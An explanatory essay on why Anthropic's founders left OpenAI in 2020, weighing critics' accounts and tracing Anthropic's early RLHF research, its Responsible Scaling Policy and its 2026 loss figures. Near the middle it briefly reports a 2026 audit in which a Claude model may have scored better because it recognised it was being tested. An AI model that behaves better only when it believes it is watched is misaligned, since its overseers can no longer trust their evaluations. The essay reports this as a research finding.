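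The notes he kept at OpenAI already record this distrust, and in late 2020 he would stay only if he no longer reported to Altman. His earlier explanations therefore left out something he believed at the time. The simplest reason he left it out is the non-disparagement agreement. By June 2026, either the agreement no longer bound him or he was willing to risk breaking it.

Amodei's incentives had also changed. In early 2022 Anthropic was a research company trying to hire people, some of whom admired OpenAI. By 2026 it was competing with OpenAI for customers and investors, and had more to gain from criticising it. He also had less to protect by being discreet, because Farrow and Marantz had published parts of his notes two months before the Bloomberg interview.

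Daniela has not given the same explanation as her brother. When the interviewer at Stanford asked why they had left, she said that all seven founders had a lot of integrity and had been "running towards something versus running away from something", according to McDowell's transcript. She said they had looked at OpenAI and thought, "it's not quite this".

That is gentler than what she said in the 2024 film, where she described a group that could not go on as it was. She may be more diplomatic, or may think that attacking a competitor wouldn't help Anthropic. But she was in the room when Altman accused her and Dario of plotting, and she led the exit negotiations, so she knows most of what Dario knows. She still describes the departure as the pursuit of a shared plan, which is some evidence that the plan was a real reason for leaving.

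The distrust that Dario now emphasises also does not explain why he left when he did. He stayed for well over a year after the quarrel about the merger veto. By the end of 2020, GPT-3 was finished, the talks about his conditions had failed, and six colleagues were ready to leave with him.

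## How do OpenAI's leaders and outside critics explain the departure?

OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the people who left, and its leaders appear to have said much less in public about the founders' motives than the founders have. When reporters put the Amodeis' accusations to Sam Altman, he mostly disputed details or did not remember the incidents. He came closest to naming a motive when he recalled that in early 2020 he had accused the siblings of "political behavior".

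Greg Brockman attributes the departure to a disagreement about openness. He came to see his 2016 argument with Dario Amodei over how much to tell the public about AI as reflecting a core difference between the two companies. In his view, OpenAI trusted ordinary people with the truth, while the Amodeis wanted to choose who heard it. Dario's teams' use of private channels and printed memos is consistent with this explanation. It fits December 2020 less well, because by then OpenAI was withholding GPT-3's parameters from everyone except Microsoft.

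### Power presented as virtue

According to 龙, OpenAI's staff are blunter in private, describing Dario and Daniela as power-hungry and given to virtue signalling. They also call the siblings hypocrites for warning about AI in public while speeding up the race to build it.

Some evidence supports the charge that the founders wanted power. Dario repeatedly asked for more authority at OpenAI, and Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that seven founders hold just over half the votes on most shareholder matters. However, a separate trust elects most of the board. Leaving would also have been a very risky way to seek power, because the seven gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory for a company that had no computers, GPUs or data on its first day.

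It is harder to show that their principles were a pretence, because Dario objected to the Countries plan in writing in 2017, three years before he had a company to promote. Hagey's article in To Vima takes a middle position, that the founders left over safety and also over power, credit and "personal wounds that have never healed".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed both sides. He testified in 2025 that he had found Dario's conditions for staying unfair. But on the first page of the memo he sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. His examples included two quarrels from before the split, one between Daniela and Mira Murati and one that set Dario against Brockman and Sutskever.

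This suggests that Dario may have asked for too much, and that Altman may have let the argument get worse because he would not refuse him. A firmer chief executive might have lost Dario sooner, or kept him on clear terms. The memo has limits as evidence, though. Sutskever wrote it at the independent directors' request, but he already thought they should dismiss Altman. His source for the story about Daniela was Murati, who was on the other side of that quarrel. Sutskever knew more about the quarrel with Dario because he had been a party to it.

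Sutskever also expects that the person who controls AGI will be someone "very good with the way of power", and said that choosing between the candidates will be like choosing between politicians. He said a person others would call a saint would find it very hard to gain that control. If he is right, wanting power does little to distinguish the Amodeis from Altman, Brockman or Sutskever, since all of them were trying to lead the organisation they thought would build AGI.

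Sutskever said under oath that he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. About six months before resigning, he had helped to dismiss Altman. Dario and Daniela also spoke of a vision in their early interviews. Sutskever's example suggests that someone can give this reason sincerely and still deeply distrust a former boss.

In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew wrote that the siblings left because of a disagreement over how to run an AI start-up, given how fast the technology was advancing and how risky it might be. "How to run" covers both safety policy and who was in charge, so this description is probably as precise as a single sentence on the subject can be.

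### Hao's view that they were fighting over the same project

In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that the split was a disagreement about OpenAI's approach to safety, as the founders say, but that it was also about power. In her account, Dario wanted to act on his principles and get away from Altman, but he also wanted more control over AI so that he could develop it according to his own values.

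The complaint Hao attributes to the founders was about control. They felt that Altman had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, but let people who disagreed believe they could influence those decisions until it was too late to change them. Hao reports that the Amodei siblings described his tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". A researcher who discovers that their advice never mattered has a personal grievance, but also a reason to doubt that anyone's advice about safety will be taken seriously in the future.

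Hao adds that several of the people who later left, including Dario, took their concerns about Altman to individual board members. This partly supports the New York Times report of an attempt to push Altman out but does not confirm it, because telling a director that the chief executive manipulates people is different from asking the director to remove him.

She also explains the timing, which Dario's explanation about trust does not. One of the people who left told her that, because of the scaling laws, the cost of training a leading model would keep going "up and up and up". If they wanted to start a company, this person said, "we're on a clock". Every year they stayed at OpenAI would make it more expensive to catch up. This reasoning makes sense only if they intended from the beginning to train some of the most powerful models in the world, so it counts against the idea that they planned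 to leave the race to build them.

Hao argues that Anthropic turned out to differ from OpenAI only in style. She says that, like OpenAI, it pursued scale, kept secrets while praising democratic control of AI, and talked about cooperation even though it existed because of rivalry. She writes that Dario regularly added "unlike Sam" or "unlike OpenAI" to his updates at company meetings.

Whether that is fair depends on what counts as substance. Hao objects to AGI being built by a few companies at all, so a difference in how carefully they test their models looks minor to her. Someone who thinks releasing the wrong model could cause a catastrophe would consider it enormous. Her account is persuasive on how much the two sides shared, since both believed in scaling and thought they should be the ones to build AGI, but it is less persuasive as a claim that nothing important separated them.

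In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes two rival movements: the Doomers, who want to slow AI down or at least restrict its use, and the Boomers, who want to accelerate everything. Some people in San Francisco saw Anthropic and OpenAI as the faces of these movements. Others thought the two movements were fighting over OpenAI itself, and many could not tell which side Altman was on.

Hao cites estimates that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The people this money attracted joined both OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the division between the companies even less clear. Many newcomers who were worried about AI evidently still thought OpenAI was a reasonable place to work, even after the Amodeis had decided otherwise.

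### What LessWrong made of it at the time

Users of the LessWrong forum were among the first outsiders to interpret the departure. Some had already been worried about OpenAI, and in August 2020 one had asked whether its work would unintentionally increase threats to humanity's survival.

In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, the discussion that followed the announcement, commenters knew almost nothing about the motives. The poster asked what the new project was. Another commenter pointed to OpenAI's remark that the project would involve less product development and more research, and someone else asked whether Paul Christiano's, Chris Olah's and Jan Leike's teams were leaving too. One commenter grew more pessimistic about OpenAI's effect on AI risk because of who was leaving, since nobody had yet given a reason.

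That inference was reasonable given how little information was available. Amodei, Olah and Clark had seen OpenAI from the inside and were known for caring about safety, so their decision to leave was some evidence. Anthropic had not yet announced its name, so its brand could not have influenced these commenters. But the inference depended on seeing Amodei as a safety researcher, and he had spent the previous two or three years mainly building larger models.

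Many people concerned about AI risk supported the new company. They encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy donors among them, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested in its first funding round.

### The charge of accelerating AI

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later came to reject this view. The critic had long thought of Dario as a safety researcher and was surprised to learn from Hao's book how large a part he had played in scaling up GPT. The critic concluded that the founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, speeding up AI on flawed arguments that this made it safer.

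The planning of GPT-3 is the best evidence for this. According to Hao, Dario argued that OpenAI should make its language model bigger as fast as possible, but not release it immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips then available for training neural networks. Dario wanted to use all of them at once, when researchers considered a model large-scale if it needed a few dozen. Many colleagues doubted that this would work. Some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed Dario.

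On how fast to build, Dario Amodei sided with the men he later refused to work under, against more cautious colleagues. It is therefore wrong to describe Anthropic's founders as the people at OpenAI who wanted to slow down.

The critic disputes each of the reasons Dario's circle had for going fast. One was that if OpenAI did not build such models, somebody else soon would. The critic replies that Google had invented the transformer without racing to scale it up. Even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, could not persuade its leaders to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hao likewise concludes that no other company was ready to spend so much on the idea.

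The same history includes some evidence for the founders' view. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling language models. Hao also reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into them. DeepMind might have scaled up language models on its own, although the push came from OpenAI in both cases. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, which seems plausible.

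They also hoped to gain time to make a powerful model safe before anyone else had one like it. This required OpenAI's leaders to hold the model back and competitors to learn little from OpenAI's publications. Neither condition held, since OpenAI soon offered GPT-3 to customers and several of Anthropic's founders had themselves published the scaling laws.

This part of the criticism helps explain the quarrel at OpenAI. Hao writes that Altman agreed with Dario's plan to build quickly and release slowly. If Dario helped build GPT-3 on that understanding, the early launch of the API used up the lead that had been his justification for building the model, as well as offering a product to the wrong customers. He would have had good reason to feel cheated and some reason to feel responsible.

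Another argument concerned what AI researchers call a hardware overhang. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year, so if researchers hold back for a decade, the first group to resume can train a far larger model than any before it, and society will have had no experience with anything in between. Using chips as they become available starts progress earlier but keeps the steps smaller.

Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team until early 2021, has written that this was a fairly common argument and motivation at OpenAI in its early days. In hindsight he thinks the effect was real, and he guesses that it mattered more than all the extra work safety researchers could have done if AI had advanced more slowly. He is a useful witness because he did not join Anthropic in 2021 and has since helped oversee both companies, first as a member of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's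 board and then as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But he also helped invent RLHF, which made language models much easier to sell, so he has his own reasons to hope that the acceleration did little harm.

The critic answers that demand for chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so training huge models early may increase the supply that was supposed to be the problem. This is good economics, but it does not settle how large the effect is. The critic also says that a reckless company could make the same argument for training early. That does not show the argument is false, only that you can learn little about someone's character from hearing them make it.

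The critic describes the post as one-sided. It includes admissions that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of GPT, that others shared in the work, and that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI. The post is also limited as an explanation of the exit because both sides wanted to scale up, so scaling cannot be what divided them. The critic may be right that the founders made the world more dangerous, but they could have done so because they sincerely believed a mistaken theory.

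By starting a competitor, Anthropic's founders may have accelerated AI again. Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang suggest in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) that generative AI might not have boomed so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. The founder who doubted in 2020 whether the world needed another AI laboratory seems to have had a similar worry.

### Anthropic's later conduct

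Critics of the founders' story most often object that Anthropic went on to do much of what they had left OpenAI over. Fortune reported that by September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, and Amazon's investments eventually reached $8 billion. Anthropic had also promised to pause at certain points if its safety measures were not ready, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped those promises in February 2026.

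On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. According to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, they were priced at $83 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion and each of the seven founders' holdings at more than $20 billion.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Dario's own account. He denies that he left because OpenAI took Microsoft's money or sold access to GPT-3, and his behaviour at the time mostly supports him. Someone who objected only to the terms of one deal can later accept a different deal without contradicting himself. The objection is stronger against the popular story that the founders left to get away from commerce.

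The founders reply that they can do useful safety research only on the most capable models, and that other companies and governments will listen to them only if they are at the frontier. Both require a lot of money. Dario has also said that Anthropic is not trying to cast itself as the good guys and everyone else as the bad guys, and wants to make it easier for all companies to behave well. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that he "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI", and pointed to his support for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. These statements seem somewhat at odds with the "unlike OpenAI" remarks Hao describes.

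Dario and Daniela Amodei have addressed the charge of inconsistency. In a leaked memo about seeking investment from the Gulf states, Dario acknowledged that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy. In 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's article, Daniela calls Anthropic's growth a successful disaster and wonders whether the company might accidentally make things worse.

The Anthropic founders' reply is reasonable, but OpenAI's leaders had used much the same argument in the Charter, and again to justify the capped-profit company and the API. Anyone who accepts it from Anthropic has to accept much of it from Altman as well. The founders' remaining case concerns the terms OpenAI agreed to and whether its leaders told the truth about them.

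The company's actions in 2026 are still not good evidence of its founders' motives in 2020. Founders who sincerely believed that safety depends on being at the frontier would have raised as much money as they could, but so would founders who mainly wanted power.

Suppose, for illustration, that sincere founders had a 70% chance of ending up with a giant public company and power-seekers had a 90% chance. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the chance of power-seeking from 50% to about 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)), a small change for such a dramatic event.

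Anthropic's decision to abandon the commitments is better evidence of the pressures it faced by 2026 than of what its seven founders wanted in 2020, although it seems more damaging because the commitments were about safety itself. Anthropic made them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, almost three years after the founders left OpenAI. By 2026 the company had thousands of employees, large outside investors and several strong competitors.

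The decision may be better evidence about whether their theory was right. Dario has argued that safety depends above all on having sincere leaders. If leaders he would certainly call sincere also gave up a demanding safety promise when competition increased, then part of OpenAI's behaviour in 2019 and 2020 may have come from its situation rather than Altman's character. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum sees this as a pattern. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google's DeepMind, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each time, the new laboratory recruited people who cared about safety and then came to depend on a large technology company for money and computing power.

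Anthropic's conduct in its first two years is a somewhat better guide to motive because it is closer to the departure. According to 龙, Dario's 2021 founding plan described a small safety research laboratory of about 50 people. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as Dario had wanted OpenAI to do with GPT-3. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company began selling Claude the following year. By the summer of 2023 it had 160 employees, more than three times the number Dario had planned.

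## How did the founders' scaling background shape the new company?

In his 2021 founding plan, Dario Amodei imagined a safety laboratory of about 50 people and estimated that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion, according to 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's article. A group that size could hardly expect to raise that much money. Either Amodei did not intend Anthropic to build AGI itself, or he had not worked out how a small laboratory would keep up with companies that were trying to.

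On 28 May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million, a little over 1% of his estimate. That is about $2.5 million each for 50 people, far more than salaries would require. Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems". It wanted to make large models more reliable, build tools for interpreting them, and integrate human feedback more closely into their development and use.

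None of these aims was new to the founders. The announcement listed the team's earlier work, most of it done at OpenAI, including GPT-3, scaling laws, interpretability and learning from human preferences. Amodei said he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". He also said the company would go on to deploy its systems, which critics overlook when they treat Anthropic's later products as a betrayal of a research-only laboratory.

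Jaan Tallinn led the round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit. Several of the backers cared about AI risk for its own sake, so they were probably more patient than ordinary investors. But few people like them had hundreds of millions of dollars to spare, so a laboratory that needed that much couldn't be very choosy about its investors. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, which it said would pay for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of computationally intensive models. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round. FTX collapsed seven months later, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

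### Why a safety laboratory would train large models

The founders wanted to spend so much first because they believed that new abilities, and new dangers, appear as models grow. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, also argued that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is to have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of written principles. A small model cannot understand the principles well enough to apply them, so a researcher who tried the method on one would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

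The argument also depends on access to the model. Most outsiders could use GPT-3 only through the API, which let them test its behaviour but not look inside it or train it differently. When the founders resigned, they lost access to the model they had built. If OpenAI had let independent researchers work on the parameters under supervision, a laboratory of 50 people might have done a lot of useful safety research without a large computing budget.

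Without that access, the founders concluded they had to train their own models, which meant raising money from investors and eventually selling products. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off in *Core Views*, since building large models for safety research could also speed up the technology it was worried about.

Some of Anthropic's own research counts against the strongest version of this argument. When it announced its second round of funding, the company reported progress in "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models". An academic group could have afforded that work, so at least part of Anthropic's programme did not need a frontier laboratory. The findings might not hold for large models, which is why Anthropic was also studying those.

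Safety research can also use large models without using the largest. The biggest model in Anthropic's early alignment papers had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. One can therefore accept that safety researchers need large models and still think they should stay slightly behind the leading labs, where they add less to the AI race.

Anthropic seems to have given some people the impression that it would avoid pushing the AI frontier with its releases. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on an AI risk forum, Amodei led the investor Dustin Moskovitz to believe that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post also describes this as Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, but not as a hard public commitment. A promise about launches would still have let the company train any model privately, which would have fitted Amodei's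 earlier wish that OpenAI build GPT-3 quickly and release it slowly.

### Testing alignment at seven sizes

In December 2021 Anthropic published its first large alignment study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues. Jared Kaplan was its last author, and the design closely resembles his scaling work at OpenAI. Askell and colleagues used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They could then measure how the results of any safety technique changed with model size, as Kaplan had done for loss.

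By the rule from the GPT-3 paper, training the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, on about 400 billion tokens took 6 × 52 billion × 400 billion operations, or about 1.25 × 10²³. Anthropic, then less than a year old, had used about two-fifths as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They first tried the easiest method, which was to put a long text of 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant behaved well, before the user's question. They also trained models to give the same probabilities for the next word without this text as with it, so that it did not take up space in every conversation. They call this context distillation.

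These simple measures helped larger models more, and they did not make the large models less capable. The second finding mattered because researchers worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability in exchange for safer behaviour. If that loss were large, companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to skip the safety measures.

Askell and colleagues then compared three ways of teaching a model what is good. Imitation learning trains it to copy good examples, binary discrimination trains it to tell right answers from wrong ones, and ranked preference modelling trains it to give better answers higher scores. Ranking worked much better than imitation and often improved faster as models grew, while binary discrimination did about as well as imitation. The models needed fewer human judgements if they were first trained on public data that recorded people's preferences, such as votes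 on Stack Exchange and Reddit.

Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the preferred method on a much larger scale in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They hired people to hold written conversations with a model, which offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and chose the more useful reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

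From these choices, Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, which gives each reply a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training then adjusted the assistant's parameters to raise the preference model's scores for its replies. It also penalized moving too far from the original language model, because an assistant that drifts far enough may produce odd replies that score well but that people dislike.

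Bai and colleagues also found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the distance the assistant had moved, using a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Doubling the gain in score therefore took about four times as much movement. Physicists who had spent years fitting curves would think to look for a simple pattern like this.

The alignment tax depended strongly on model size. After this training, small models did worse on many ordinary tests of ability. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no examples, and about as well when given some. Someone who tested only small models would have concluded that safety training makes models less capable.

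Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A model rewarded only for being helpful would assist with harmful requests, while one rewarded only for avoiding harm tended to refuse difficult questions. Training on both sets of comparisons reduced the conflict but didn't remove it, and larger models handled the mixed training better.

Anthropic has since reported a similar pattern in much stronger systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported results for four models that Anthropic had put through the same later stage of training. Anthropic used automated audits to score their misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base, scored 2.67. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered Kaplan's figures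 in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan called the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

These results suggest that researchers who study only small models will misjudge which safety techniques work, which was half of the founding argument. The founders also feared that danger grows with scale, but the larger models here were mostly easier to train well, and someone could reasonably take that as a reason to worry less. The founders would presumably reply that polite answers to crowdworkers in 2022 are weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave when it could deceive the people judging it.

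### What was new and what came from OpenAI

Two of Anthropic's founders had helped develop RLHF years before they started the company. Anthropic's contribution was to apply it to open-ended conversation, collect comparisons specifically about harm, update the assistant about once a week with new feedback, and measure the effects across seven model sizes. It also published much of the data.

Researchers who stayed at OpenAI were doing very similar work. In March 2022, about a month before Anthropic's paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 130 times as large.

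This weakens the claim that the founders had to leave to do this research. OpenAI's alignment team had the models, the method and enough support from its leaders to publish first. The founders could answer that they had objected to who controlled the finished systems, and that nobody had stopped them from doing RLHF. But then their early research is not evidence that OpenAI was a bad place for safety work.

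OpenAI found that human feedback made a small model more useful than a huge one, so a company could save a lot of money by investing in alignment research. Companies adopt a technique like that without appeals to a chief executive's conscience, although they may adopt it only as far as it helps sales.

### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

The third early paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022), comes closest to stating the founders' worldview. It argues that large models are unusual in combining a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. The predictable loss attracts investment, but investors and developers do not know beforehand what abilities a model will have.

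Ganguli and colleagues returned to GPT-3's jump in arithmetic as evidence, noting that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right.

They also tested Anthropic's own models on a task no developer had planned for. They gave the models records of criminal defendants from Florida, with a few examples, and asked whether each defendant would be arrested again. As the models grew, both their accuracy and their racial bias approached those of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used for this purpose. Larger models became more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend, compared with white defendants.

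The recidivism test is arguably stronger evidence than the jump in arithmetic, which depends partly on strict marking. It showed, unexpectedly, that a general text predictor could perform the task at all and that it had learned a harmful bias along with the skill. A developer who had not thought of trying court records would have released the model without knowing about the ability or the bias.

Ganguli and colleagues, several of whom had helped discover the scaling laws, described a weakness in those laws. A laboratory that accepted this needed a way to find out what a new model could do before its customers did.

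### Putting the lessons into rules

Anthropic's best-known answer was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) describes as modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would require stricter security and safeguards than one that could not.

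The founders' scaling background shows in the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's "effective compute" had increased fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A developer can estimate it from the model's loss. If a new method lets a model reach a certain loss with a quarter of the usual compute, its effective compute is four times the compute actually used. The first two people to oversee the policy were Sam McCandlish and then Kaplan, who had led the scaling research at OpenAI.

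The policy also addressed a problem from the founders' time at OpenAI. The veto over releases that Amodei reportedly asked for in 2020 would have depended on his team's judgement each time. With thresholds written in advance, colleagues can argue about evidence rather than one another's motives. But Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite the policy, as it did when it dropped its promises to pause.

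The company's legal form followed a similar logic. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. In an ordinary company, a shareholder might sue directors who turned down profits for the sake of safety. A public benefit corporation's stated purpose gives directors a defence against such a suit. The public has little protection if directors choose profit, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for neglecting that purpose.

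One founder had argued for a nonprofit, but OpenAI had struggled to fund one, which was a good reason to hesitate. A public benefit corporation can sell shares directly, although its investors have an ordinary, uncapped interest in its profits.

In 2023 Anthropic described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake and would choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. OpenAI had also left the final decision to people without a stake. The main difference is that Anthropic's trustees choose directors and do not run anything themselves. Under the 2023 design, investors kept limited power, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

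These arrangements were not necessarily all responses to Altman, since any company that wanted both investors and a public mission might have chosen a similar form. They also would not have prevented the quarrel that angered Amodei most. Microsoft got its power over mergers from a contract. An investor could ask a public benefit corporation for the same term, and no legal form ensures that a chief executive tells colleagues what is in the contract.

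### Kaplan's revision of 2026

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published the loss of every major Claude model since 2023. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's figures and suggested that laboratories use loss to decide when to slow down. These figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success.

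The figures below come from 机器之心. Ability here means the score on AECI, Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

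The first three models have the same loss, but the third is much more capable than the first because Anthropic had improved the later training. OpenAI's models show this even more clearly, as GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model OpenAI had trained heavily to reason, but scored 137 to o3's 149. In 2022 the founders had warned that smooth changes in loss could hide abilities that appeared suddenly, and now ability could rise without any change in loss.

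Kaplan claimed that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish made the same point that day and added that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. A training run's total compute has become a poor guide to the model's capabilities, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

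Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313, and Fable 5.2's is about 24% lower. Under the 2020 formula, with the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute, a reduction of that size would take about 260 times as much compute. The calculation is only illustrative, because they measured different models on different text, but it shows why better methods are so valuable. Without them, even a seemingly small reduction in loss would require much more hardware.

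This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Amodei's 2017 hypothesis, in which clever techniques matter very little. It also makes some laws look outdated. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, pointed out that California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it could miss some very capable ones. Anthropic had proposed in June that the threshold be ten times lower.

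But Kaplan did not say that compute had stopped mattering. He called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

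Under this model, doubling the labour alone, whether from people or AI, makes progress about 46% faster. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed. Compute matters because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli was responding to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. After allowing for extra research compute, he put AI's share below half.

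Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less compute to reach the same capabilities. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models a great deal but barely help small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that never trained large models might discard it. If many important techniques are like this, much of the algorithmic progress would not have happened without scale, so the two are not rival explanations of AI progress.

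According to 自由時報, Anthropic did not publish which algorithms it had used or how much each had contributed, so outsiders cannot yet work out the proportions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Founders who published the scaling laws in 2020 now keep the equivalent knowledge secret, which is at least consistent with the fear Amodei had expressed at OpenAI of speeding up competitors.

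The revision makes the 2021 founding plan look too pessimistic about the cost of a large training run and too optimistic about what a small company could do with that money. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, not much more than Anthropic raised in its first round. But 50 people with that budget would have nothing left for the experiments needed to decide what to train. By late 2026 Anthropic had thousands of employees and was using thousands of environments for reinforcement learning alone.

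## How have Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's leaders dealt with each other since?

When OpenAI announced the departures in December 2020, Sam Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". For almost two years the companies had little to do with each other in public. They had agreed not to disparage one another, and Anthropic had promised not to recruit from OpenAI for a year. Anthropic also had no product that could take customers from OpenAI. Their researchers separately published very similar work on RLHF about a month apart in 2022.

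### The rush to release ChatGPT

In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters reported this in June 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, in an article that ARY News also published as *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The story is plausible. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had reported something similar in The Atlantic in November 2023, although the two teams of reporters may have spoken to some of the same employees.

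Two weeks is too short to build a chatbot from scratch, so OpenAI must already have had nearly everything it needed, including a suitable language model and a way to train it on human feedback. The rumour probably changed the launch date much more than the product. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have waited a few weeks or months, perhaps until it had a better model.

Even a few months may have mattered, because Google's leaders changed course on large models only after they had seen ChatGPT. But they would presumably have reacted the same way to a launch in the spring of 2023, so the rumour can explain only when the boom began.

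The episode is also awkward for Anthropic, which was holding back the first version of Claude in line with Dario Amodei's idea of building quickly and releasing slowly. If Reuters is right, the unreleased chatbot still led OpenAI to speed up its own launch, because OpenAI could not tell that Anthropic meant to wait.

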